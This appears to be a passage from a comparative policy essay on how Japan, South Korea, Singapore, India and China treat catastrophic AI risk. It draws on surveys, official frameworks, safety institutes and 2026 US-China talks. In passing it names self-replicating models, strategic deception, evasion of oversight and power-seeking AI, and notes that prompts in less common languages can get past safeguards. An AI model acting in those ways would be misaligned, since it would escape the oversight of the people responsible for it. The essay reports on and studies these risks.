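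Translation can blur the subject further, though this explains little in the four countries compared here. Chinese *anquan*, Hindi *suraksha* and Malay *keselamatan* each cover both safety and security, so someone reading about AI *anquan* may not know whether the author means a hacked server, a threat to the state or a machine that nobody can stop. But Korean has separate words, *anjeon* for safety and *boan* for security. Japanese also distinguishes them, and the name of Japan's institute uses the English word "safety" written in Japanese script. Officials in India and Singapore wrote their main texts in English.

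Officials may also be afraid of sounding alarmist. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views under social pressure. In a ministry where everyone does this, each worried official may believe that nobody else is worried. Kuran argues that opinion can then seem to change suddenly, once a few people speak up and others feel safe to join them. Ha Jung-woo's admission in October 2026 that AI had become more dangerous fits this pattern, but he may instead have first become alarmed because of that summer's incidents. Memos and minutes from before the summer would help to show whether he was already worried.

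Because of these mechanisms, a text's silence about catastrophe is weaker evidence that the group that wrote it is unconcerned, but it is still evidence. Suppose a worried drafting group would mention catastrophe 43 per cent of the time, as in the example, and an unworried one 10 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of group were equally common, an omission would lower the chance that the group was worried from 50 to 39 per cent. Someone who claims that the group was worried anyway needs other evidence.

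One way to get such evidence is a list experiment, which social scientists use to study embarrassing opinions. Half of a sample see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "advanced AI could cause a catastrophe". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has had to reveal their own answer. The method needs many people, and few governments have even 400 officials working on AI. With 200 in each half and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

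If a paper is describing catastrophic risk in other terms, we would also expect its remedies to help with that risk. Ee and Kraprayoon, for example, write about AI agents mainly as tools for criminals, and cite an experiment in which agents completed entire scams 36 per cent of the time. They want companies to test safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, because prompts in less common languages can get past them. Such tests would make fraud harder, but they would not show whether a model resists being shut down. Ee and Kraprayoon seem worried about crime and espionage, and there is no need to read this as a polite way of discussing loss of control.

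### Scoring four official documents

A simple scale can separate words from commitments. It scores a document by the most that its authors do about mass death, social collapse or loss of human control, including warning signs such as models that copy themselves:

- Level 0: they do not mention it.
- Level 1: they mention it, for example in a list of risks.
- Level 2: they attach a duty or a test to it.
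- Level 3: they attach money to it.

By this scale, Britain's £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control is at level 3.

The scores depend on whether a coder counts voluntary recommendations as duties, and whether they count a general duty when the danger is never named. The strict score below counts neither, and the generous score counts both.

| Country | Document | Relevant content | Strict | Generous |
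|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business (2024) | Asks developers of advanced AI to follow the Hiroshima code, which covers biological weapons and models that copy themselves | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (passed in 2024, in force from 2026) | Requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks, without naming catastrophe | 0 | 2 |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024) | Calls for research on controlling models and for early detection of abilities such as autonomous replication | 1 | 2 |
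| India | India AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Lists loss of control and recommends human override and circuit breakers | 1 | 2 |

On the generous reading, all four documents reach level 2 and none reaches level 3, so the scale barely distinguishes the countries. Three of the four refer directly to catastrophic risk, which is evidence against the idea that Asian governments treat it as unmentionable.

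South Korea's law has the lowest strict score even though it is the only one of the four texts that binds companies. It defines AI safety in terms of protecting people's lives, bodies and property, which is broad enough to include catastrophe. But a company might meet its duty to reduce risks by concentrating on biased or inaccurate output, without ever considering loss of control. The hidden-concern argument fits this law better than it fits the other texts, but it is unclear from the text alone whether lawmakers had catastrophe in mind.

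Japan's score depends heavily on the choice of document. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as its examples of harm, so it would score 0. The business guidelines score higher because they refer to the G7's Hiroshima code. Here international drafting added catastrophic risks to a Japanese text, although the consensus mechanism implies that drafting removes them.

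### South Korea's founding list

Asia Business Daily's report on the Korean institute's opening included three groups of AI risks:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Technical limitations | Malfunctions, hallucinations (confident false answers), bias |
| Loss of control | Autonomous replication, AI weapon systems, superintelligence |
| Human misuse | Harmful information, hacking, deepfakes |

The newspaper gave the list without quoting the institute, and its English text is partly machine-translated, so the exact wording may not be the institute's. But Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, which covers the same event, also lists technical limitations, misuse and loss of control as the dangers the institute was set up to address. Both reports probably drew on the science ministry's briefing.

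The list is therefore fairly good evidence that the official description of the institute's purpose in 2024 included loss of control and superintelligence. It counts against the claim that the subject was foreign to Korean officials. They may have borrowed the terms from Britain or from the new network of institutes, whose launch Kim Myung-joo had just attended in San Francisco, but they were willing to use them.

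The money went to other risks. Kim told reporters that the following year's budget already included funds for countermeasures against deepfakes, and that the institute would run safety evaluations on them. On the scale above, this puts deepfakes at level 3 and loss of control at level 1. Watermarks and labels, which Kim discussed as ways of identifying AI-generated content, would not stop a model from copying itself. The institute opened with eight people on loan from its parent body, so it had to choose what to do first.

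*AI Safety Policy*, the Korea AI Safety Institute's public description of its policy work, is milder than the list. It gives five responsibilities: policy research, national security, advice to companies, assessment of AI's effects on society and the economy, and an information system for risks and incidents. Loss of control does not appear. An official worried about it could still pursue it through the information system, which is meant to cover model capabilities as well as incidents. The page covers only policy, so it gives little information about what the institute's evaluators test.

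### What people say when asked

Surveys avoid the problem of official drafting, but the best-known international ones have another limitation, which is that they do not ask about catastrophe.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 5,023 in the United States. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel". People could answer that they were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. These answers don't distinguish people who fear extinction from people who fear a faulty chatbot, since both would choose concern.

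Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), conducted by Gallup, is more relevant because it asks about the future. It surveyed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. Its question described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" and asked whether it would "mostly HELP or mostly HARM people in this country in the next 20 years". A person who expected catastrophe would presumably answer "harm", but so would someone who expected unemployment.

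Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The survey asked "How concerned are you about these potential negative outcomes of AI" and listed 13 risks of a particular use of AI, such as job loss, hacking, system failure and harmful use. Loss of control was not among them, so even a perfect survey of this kind would make the public appear to care only about responsible AI.

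They also asked how the benefits of that use of AI compared with its risks. The next table shows the national figures for this question and for Pew's.

| Question | Survey | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Poushter and colleagues | 28% | 16% | Not surveyed | 19% | 50% |
| Equally concerned and excited | Poushter and colleagues | 55% | 61% | Not surveyed | 39% | 38% |
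| Heard or read a lot about AI | Poushter and colleagues | 53% | 21% | Not surveyed | 14% | 47% |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI | Poushter and colleagues | 41% | 55% | Not surveyed | 89% | 44% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | Gillespie and colleagues | 41% | 49% | 47% | 55% | 35% |

Among the 25 countries Pew surveyed, South Korea had the smallest share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI, 34 percentage points below the United States. But the gap shrinks to 11 points after adding those who were equally concerned and excited. That broader group made up 77 per cent of Koreans, 83 per cent of Japanese and 88 per cent of Americans. Most Koreans and Japanese had mixed feelings, including concern.

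Trust in the state could explain why the Indian public leaves AI to officials, since 89 per cent of Indians in the Pew survey trusted their country to regulate it. Trust is a poor explanation of low concern in Japan, where a smaller share of people trusted their country to do so than in the United States. Lack of information doesn't fit Japan either, because a larger share of people there had heard a lot about AI than in any other country surveyed.

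*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 39 per cent of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited about it, compared with 19 per cent of those who had heard a little. If ignorance kept Korean concern down, one would expect those who had heard more to be less excited. Age may account for some of the difference, since 52 per cent of Koreans under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 6 per cent of those aged 50 or over. Koreans had also probably heard more about new products than about loss of control.

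The most recent results are in *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos asks people separately whether products and services that use AI make them excited and whether they make them nervous, so a person can agree with both. In India, 79 per cent were excited and 63 per cent nervous, and in Singapore 61 and 58 per cent. South Koreans were among the most enthusiastic, with 74 per cent excited. Ipsos relies mostly on online panels, which in countries such as India and Thailand tend to be more urban and educated than the population.

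Indians are becoming more cautious about AI. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that nervousness rose more in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed. Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of Indians who thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks fell from 72 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2024. Durable cultural attitudes do not easily explain either result, though neither shows that more Indians fear catastrophe.

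American researchers asked more relevant questions in a 2018 survey of American adults, reproduced in GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*. Respondents considered global risks, meaning events that could have "a significant negative impact for at least 10 percent of the world's population". They were also asked about machines that could outperform typical people at almost all economically relevant tasks, and 12 per cent expected the result to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. Putting these questions to people in Tokyo, Seoul, Singapore and Delhi would measure concern about catastrophe better than asking them again about excitement.

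The answers would still need careful interpretation. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that attitudes to AI have several sides, that people's idea of what AI is keeps changing, and that the research is fragmented. A Japanese respondent thinking of a household robot and an American thinking of a chatbot could answer differently even if they feared catastrophe equally.

### East and West, or rich and poor

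In Pew's data, concern about AI differs more between Asia and the West than between high-income and middle-income countries. The median share of people who were mainly concerned was 39 per cent across the 13 countries in Europe, North America and Australia, and about 24 per cent across Japan, South Korea, India and Indonesia. It was 36 per cent across the 16 high-income countries and 31 per cent across the nine middle-income ones.

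But the East–West gap has many exceptions. Indonesia, at 32 per cent, was more concerned than Germany or Sweden, and Germany was almost level with Japan. Nigeria, Israel and Turkey were all less concerned than Japan, and Brazil was nearly as concerned as the United States. Asian traditions cannot explain low concern in Nigeria, and a theory about Western fear of machines would have to explain Brazil's level of concern. Four Asian countries are also too few to represent the continent.

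Gillespie and colleagues found almost the same level of concern about the 13 risks in advanced and emerging economies, with 79 and 78 per cent of people respectively reporting moderate or high concern. But half of the people in emerging economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 38 per cent in advanced economies. On this question, Japan was close to the advanced average, while South Korea and Singapore were nearer the emerging one, despite being rich.

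The World Risk Poll found the opposite relationship with income. In Eastern Africa, 51 per cent of people expected AI mostly to do harm and 22 per cent expected it mostly to help. In Southern Asia, the figures were 36 and 31 per cent. The most optimistic countries were rich ones in Asia and Europe. In South Korea, 70 per cent expected AI mostly to help, compared with 67 per cent in Finland, 62 per cent in Japan and 59 per cent in Germany. In the United States, only 32 per cent did.

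Southeast Asia falls between these groups, with 33 per cent expecting AI mostly to help and 27 per cent expecting it mostly to harm. Roupakia (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia*, reports that 36 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women in the region expected AI mostly to help, compared with 42 and 35 per cent worldwide. The worldwide figures match those of the 2021 poll, so this comparison probably uses 2021 data, although the article describes a later edition of the poll.

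Part of the conflict between the surveys may come from who answered them. In the World Risk Poll, 44 per cent of people with internet access expected AI mostly to help, against 28 per cent of those without it. In a poor country, a survey that reaches mainly people who are online will find more optimism than one that also reaches villages without access. The date matters as well, because the poll predates the release of ChatGPT. The wording of the questions may matter most. Finland was among the most optimistic countries in 2021, but in the later study by Gillespie and colleagues only 32 per cent of Finns thought the benefits of particular uses of AI outweighed the risks.

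Religion is the strongest cultural clue to attitudes toward AI in the World Risk Poll. Worldwide, 48 per cent of people who did not consider religion important in their daily lives expected AI mostly to help, compared with 32 per cent of those who did. The gap remained among people with both internet access and higher education, at 64 against 47 per cent. Only 17 per cent of people in Eastern Asia said religion was important to them, compared with 58 per cent of Americans, so lower religiosity could explain some of the region's optimism about AI. It cannot explain most of that optimism, because even among less religious Americans only 43 per cent expected AI mostly to help, far below the Japanese average. The result also concerns how important religion is to people, so it gives little support to theories about the content of Shinto or Christianity.

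### In what sense each country is low

A low profile can mean little public worry, little expert concern or little institutional attention. Expert concern is the hardest to judge, because the surveys of AI researchers compare regional views on when powerful AI will arrive, but not on its dangers. Individuals such as Yamakawa and Choi Dae-seon are plainly concerned, but nobody knows how typical they are.

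In Japan, concern seems low mainly in the institutional sense. Officials have endorsed an international code that covers some catastrophic risks, but the domestic law leaves them out and the safety institute has spent its money mainly on other work. Among the public, 83 per cent were at least as concerned as excited about AI, but Koskinen's observation that existential risk is almost unheard of there suggests that they worry about other things.

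South Korea has the strongest evidence of low public worry, at least up to early 2025. Its institutions were also spending little on loss of control when the institute opened, although officials had already named it as a problem in the founding list. Hidden concern among officials is most plausible here, because they already had words for the risk in 2024 and spoke more freely in 2026. Any such concern had little effect on how the institute spent its first budget.

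Singapore fits none of the three meanings well. More than half of Singaporeans surveyed by Ipsos said AI makes them nervous, and the government has written openly about autonomous replication and control. Its main framework has no binding duties or dedicated funding, but the same is true of most governments' frameworks in Europe and North America.

India's low public concern looks more like the absence of an opinion. In Pew's survey, 35 per cent of Indians had heard nothing about AI, and 26 per cent gave no answer when asked how it made them feel. But most Indians polled by Ipsos said AI products made them nervous, and Stanford HAI recorded rising nervousness in the country. Institutional attention is more clearly low, because the government's committee listed loss of control as a risk but offered remedies designed mainly for systems that make mistakes.

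## China: a test of the cultural explanation

China shares much of the Confucian and Buddhist heritage that writers use to explain low concern about AI catastrophe in Japan and South Korea, but it also has companies that build models close to the frontier. If these traditions make a catastrophe seem remote, concern should have stayed low in China even as its models improved. If concern is low because frontier labs are far away, it should have risen in China sooner than in Japan or South Korea.

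### Shared heritage, different position

China does not share Japan's Shinto heritage, so it cannot test claims about Shinto in particular. The Communist Party also attacked Confucian teaching and religious practice for much of Mao Zedong's rule, and a defender of the cultural explanation could argue that the old traditions lost their hold. But the chatbot experiments by Folk, Wu and Heine suggest that seeing machines as companions, the attitude these traditions are supposed to produce, is more common in China than in Japan. If that attitude stopped people from worrying about control, the effect should be strongest in China.

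Unlike Japan, China has models that trail the best American ones by only months, which makes it a better test of the cultural explanation. Some Western observers had not expected China to come so close. The forum post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects old forecasts, including one that China had "neither the resources nor any interest in competing with the US" to develop artificial general intelligence.

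### A forecast from April 2023

In April 2023, just after China published draft rules on generative AI, some people in the West hoped that Beijing might join a treaty to limit the technology. Lao Mein (2023), a LessWrong user in China, tried to dispel that hope in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*. He wrote that effective altruists had been trying to build an AI safety field in the country for more than five years, and "I see no field". He thought that on its current path "it will be the same in 5 more years".

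He gave several reasons. He wrote that China punishes strange ideas more harshly than America does, and that the concept of effective altruism is "foreign and repulsive to the Chinese mindset". In his view, Chinese scientists who mentioned AI risk in their papers were only using the words that Western journals wanted, much as they had learned to write about diversity. He also found it absurd to imagine a scientist asking a friend in the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to consider limits on AI while the United States was trying to cripple China's industry.

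Lao Mein's five-year forecast runs until April 2028 but already looks wrong. A month after his post, prominent Chinese academics and business leaders signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He could name only one significant safety group, Anyuan, and said it was merely trying to recruit people to the field. In 2025 Anyuan, known in English as Concordia AI, wrote a risk framework with one of the country's leading state-backed laboratories. A university professor lectured at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, but was not there to propose a treaty, so Lao Mein's narrower point about treaties still stands.

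Lao Mein's replies to commenters are also hard to reconcile with the idea that catastrophic risk is foreign to Chinese thinking. He wrote that AI safety "isn't even a weird concept here" and that people were generally receptive but soon forgot about it. When he raised the risk with colleagues, they typically said it sounded interesting and that they would consider changing jobs if a company working on it paid well. He knew of only one group doing technical work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), and its founder paid for everything himself. These details support the funding explanation better than the cultural one. His strongest objection was to effective altruism, and he urged people to separate AI safety from it.

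### From a few scientists to the Politburo

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Chinese technical experts have worried about catastrophic AI risk since at least the late 2010s. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on a set of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. In 2021 an advisory committee under the science ministry asked people to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Both came more than a year before ChatGPT, so the worldwide alarm of 2023 cannot explain them.

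The table lists the main steps since then, who was behind each one, and whether it obliges anyone to act.

| Date | Step | Main drivers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms on human control | Science ministry's advisers, chaired by Xue Lan | No |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | An American non-profit; Chinese scientists signed | No |
| October 2023 onwards | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Andrew Yao and foreign scientists | No |
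| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | British government, which invited China | No |
| July 2024 | Party decision to set up a system for supervising AI safety | Party leadership | On officials, in general terms |
| December 2024 | Safety commitments by 17 companies | Industry alliance guided by the industry ministry | No |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | Experts centred on Tsinghua University, with government support | No |
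| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Xi Jinping and the leadership | Sets priorities for officials |
| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | No |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Standards committee under the internet regulator | No |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel with the United States | Xi, Donald Trump and their trade negotiators | No published duties |

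At Bletchley, China signed a declaration that mentioned possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain had chosen the subject, and its decision to invite China was controversial at home. Chinese initiative played a larger part in the International Dialogues, since Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, is one of their main conveners. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

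Yao said much the same at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, telling the audience that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". This weakens the objection, which Lao Mein might have raised, that these scientists were telling foreigners what they wanted to hear.

The party decision of July 2024 was less explicit. It placed AI safety among public-safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity without saying which AI risks it meant, and the official explanation referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An official from Jiangsu province then wrote in the party newspaper, People's Daily, that China needed research on "frontier safety technology" and on controlling general-purpose models. The Politburo readout of April 2025 went further, warning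 of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calling for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

### A safety institute without testers

Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed in 2024 to become China's answer to the British and American safety institutes. The result was a network of existing bodies, which avoided the need to choose a winner. The China AI Safety and Development Association shares its address and telephone number with a Tsinghua office, and its members include research institutes that already test models. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

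Singer and colleagues found no sign in June 2025 that the association had its own staff, budget or testing programme. Its website was only in English, and it seemed mainly to represent China abroad. They conclude that the government probably backed it mostly to take part in international discussions, while the experts behind it seem to be sincerely worried. The diplomatic explanation thus applies here to a great power, but it explains the government's motives much better than the scientists'.

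The association's agenda still conflicts with the heritage account. A document it circulated at its launch in Paris called for warning thresholds for AI systems "that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". When France and India announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier, neither government discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. On this evidence France was closer to India than to China, which does not fit a division between East and West.

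### Frameworks and company promises

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their framework in July 2025. It sorts models by risk into green, yellow and red zones. Models in the green zone need only routine precautions, those in the yellow zone need tighter controls, and developers should stop developing or deploying those in the red zone unless they can reduce the risk. The framework covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons.

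The laboratory and its collaborators then applied this scheme to recent Chinese and American models and put none of them in the red zone. Some reasoning models fell into the yellow zone for self-replication or strategic deception, and most models did so for their power to persuade people. Koskinen found no tests of these kinds in the publications of Japan's institute. The tests don't restrain anybody, because the framework is voluntary and a laboratory that builds models helped write it.

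The government's AI Safety Governance Framework has wider standing. In the first version, published in September 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee raised the possibility that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, a year later, added trustworthy use and the prevention of loss of control to the guiding principles. The framework is still guidance, and on the scale used earlier for official texts in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, it would score 1 on the strict reading and 2 on the generous one, the same as Singapore's and India's. Having frontier developers at home did not lead China to write a stronger document than Singapore or India did.

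Chinese companies have mostly followed the state. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the international safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, then accepted a domestic version organised by an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides.

This sequence also fits poorly with the distance explanation. If being near the frontier is what raises concern, engineers and companies should have been the first to worry, but in China the first public warnings came from professors and a retired diplomat, years before DeepSeek made the country's models famous. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, the leadership's most urgent message was to spread AI through the economy.

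### Summits in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar, expected broader talks that might cover AI's effect on youth employment. Loss of control was not prominent in either description.

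China's commerce ministry announced that the first talks took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he urged that AI remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). In its account of the talks, the Chinese side stressed a different danger, the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). The two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

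Bessent afterwards suggested topics closer to catastrophic risk. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that his list included AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. In November he also hoped that the two governments would exchange standards for testing large models, according to the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix's (凤凰网) *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

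Two days later the leaders met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the words of the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement is missing from every written statement released after the talks. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

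In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). If Western stories about rebellious machines made Western governments fearful and Eastern traditions made Eastern ones relaxed, the opposite positions would have been more likely. But Xi's call is weak evidence of concern about AI, because a country slightly behind gains from any limit that also binds the country ahead.

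### Evidence that concern is low

The best evidence against widespread concern comes from students at China's two most prestigious universities. Corvino and Li (2024), writing in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society, and 7.5 per cent took the opposite view. The students strongly supported government regulation but ranked AI low among threats to humanity's existence. Yao and Xue, the country's best-known voices on catastrophic risk, both teach at Tsinghua, but their presence had evidently not made most students pessimistic.

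Like the international surveys, the 80 per cent figure is little evidence of views on catastrophe, but AI's low ranking among existential threats is more relevant. *Survey* drew closely on a poll by Rethink Priorities, an American research group, for its questions, according to its forum version. Comparisons with the West are still harder to make, because elite students in Beijing are a very different sample from the adults whom most Western pollsters interview.

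The wider Chinese public also seems optimistic. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. However, the question does not mention catastrophe, and the Chinese sample has the same urban bias as the Indian one. There is also a small piece of evidence on the other side. One commenter on Lao Mein's post said that a Chinese magazine had interviewed them about AI safety, and that the article drew more than 100,000 views on the messaging service WeChat and only positive comments.

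In September 2026, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about Dario Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) shows that the dispute was mainly about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and his request that Washington keep advanced chips from China, although Guo's remark sounds like a dismissal of catastrophic risk. Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" because of its proposals to contain China.

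*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that, around the same time, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". A government that thought AI was harmless would not need such a system. It is less clear which risks he meant, because the word *anquan* covers both safety and security.

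In practice, official "AI safety" in China has mostly meant controlling content. The country's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI came into force in 2022 and 2023, and Singer and colleagues describe the main concern behind them as keeping AI output from undermining the party's control of information. In February 2024 the cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. The committee listed 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and told companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In one sentence, it also asked them to pay attention to long-term risks such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no test for these.

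The rules that bind Chinese companies are mainly about what models say, and the texts that deal seriously with loss of control are not binding. China's strict rules are therefore not evidence of concern about catastrophe. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports that even in November 2026 a senior Chinese official described the regional discussion as being about the "safe deployment and responsible application" of AI, a phrase that officials in Tokyo or Delhi could also have used.

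### Party, rivalry and a small circle

One-party rule makes official concern hard to interpret. Chinese academics often advise the leadership, and most university presidents are party officials, so a few respected professors can put an idea into a national document without first winning over the public. A Chinese researcher who resigned and denounced an employer, as Jacob Coxon did in America, would also take a much bigger risk. China could therefore have a lot of official attention to catastrophic AI risk with little public discussion, while a democracy with the same number of worried experts would show the opposite. The party also has its own reasons to dislike anything it cannot control, including chatbots that criticise Xi and agents that copy themselves.

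Rivalry with Washington distorts the evidence in both directions. It gives Beijing a reason to talk about safety, which wins support in developing countries and makes America look reckless, but also a reason to distrust proposals to slow down. The United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders discussed human control in Shenzhen.

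*What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), an article by a Tsinghua researcher in the state newspaper China Daily, argues that defining AI risk has become a contest between countries. On this view, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it, while China's slogan that AI safety is a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong does not deny that the dangers are real, and calls for technical research and emergency plans. But if every government chooses which risks to emphasise for strategic reasons, Xi's statements about AI risk are weak evidence of what he fears.

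The third difficulty is that the record depends on very few people. Singer and colleagues name four as notable in building the association: Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned the United Nations Security Council about extinction. The same names recur in the 2021 norms, the dialogues, the Bletchley process and the launch in Paris. Three of the four had lived abroad for years. Yao spent most of his career in the United States before moving to Tsinghua in 2004, Xue took his doctorate in the United States, and Fu was ambassador in London. If any of them had worked on another subject, the dated record might be much thinner.

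These factors help explain how the worried scientists gained influence, but not why they were worried. The strong version of the cultural explanation, that the heritage prevents concern, is wrong, because people who grew up with it have given some of the world's most outspoken warnings about extinction, and those warnings have found official backers. A weaker version, that the heritage lowers average concern, could still be true. It fits the student survey, and a country of 1.4 billion people would produce a few alarmed professors anyway. But decades of rapid growth, during which new technology visibly improved people's lives, would also make students optimistic, so the survey cannot show that the heritage is responsible.

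### Control and symbiosis

The evidence from China is more compatible with the narrower claim that culture shapes how people express their concern. Chinese officials have been consistent in their wording. In 2021 the science ministry's advisers wanted AI "always under human control", and Xi used nearly the same phrase in Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. Officials usually pair safety with development and expect the state to be in charge of both. They seldom mention rebellion or extinction, although some of their scientific advisers do.

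Chinese officials talk about keeping control of AI, which does not fit the companion account. Yamakawa and his colleagues in Japan, who draw on an overlapping heritage, ask how people might live alongside a superintelligence if control fails. The Chinese wording is closer to that of Britain's institute. A Leninist party may find control a more natural subject than coexistence. If so, politics explains the official wording better than Confucianism does.

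Zeng's work is the best Chinese evidence for a cultural influence. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction and runs a Beijing institute that tests models for safety. He has also written principles for the "symbiosis" of humans and AI, and in 2025 he and his colleagues proposed that people and superintelligent systems should align with each other. This resembles the Japanese work, even though China has frontier labs and a very different government. But Zeng and Yamakawa could have borrowed the idea from each other or from the same science fiction. The evidence would be stronger if symbiosis appeared regularly in the work of younger Chinese safety researchers who had never worked with either of them, and only rarely in the work of their counterparts in London.

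## South Korea: from promoting industry to testing frontier models

By the end of 2026 South Korea, unlike China, had written into binding law a duty intended to prevent loss of control over AI. Its government had also co-hosted a summit on frontier risks, opened a safety institute and begun planning its own frontier model. These steps took about two and a half years, too short a time for a national culture to change much. Most have a clear date and several have a documented cause, so South Korea is a good case for testing each explanation's predictions.

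### A summit, an institute and a law

In May 2024 South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second global AI safety summit in Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on severe risks, which included models that escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Sixteen companies, including the Korean firms Naver and Samsung Electronics, promised to publish plans for managing such risks. Naver published its plan a month later, and it covered loss of control as well as misuse.

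South Korea's start fits the diplomatic explanation, in which a government takes up frontier safety because a summit gives it a role. Britain had chosen the subject six months earlier. Naver's plan fits the distance explanation a little better because the company was training its own large models, although it had also promised at the summit to publish a plan.

The AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 with seven or eight people. It had 21 by the following spring and was aiming for 30 by the end of 2025, according to ZDNet Korea's *英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다…한국은?*. Its operating budget for 2025 was ₩7.2 billion, and the government set aside another ₩11.6 billion for a research programme on "trustworthy AI capable of coexistence". That title resembles the Japanese language of symbiosis, which is slight evidence that culture shapes how people describe the problem. The institute's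 early work was less distinctive, as its staff developed a testing framework with their American, British and Japanese counterparts and began ranking the scenarios most likely to cause a national crisis.

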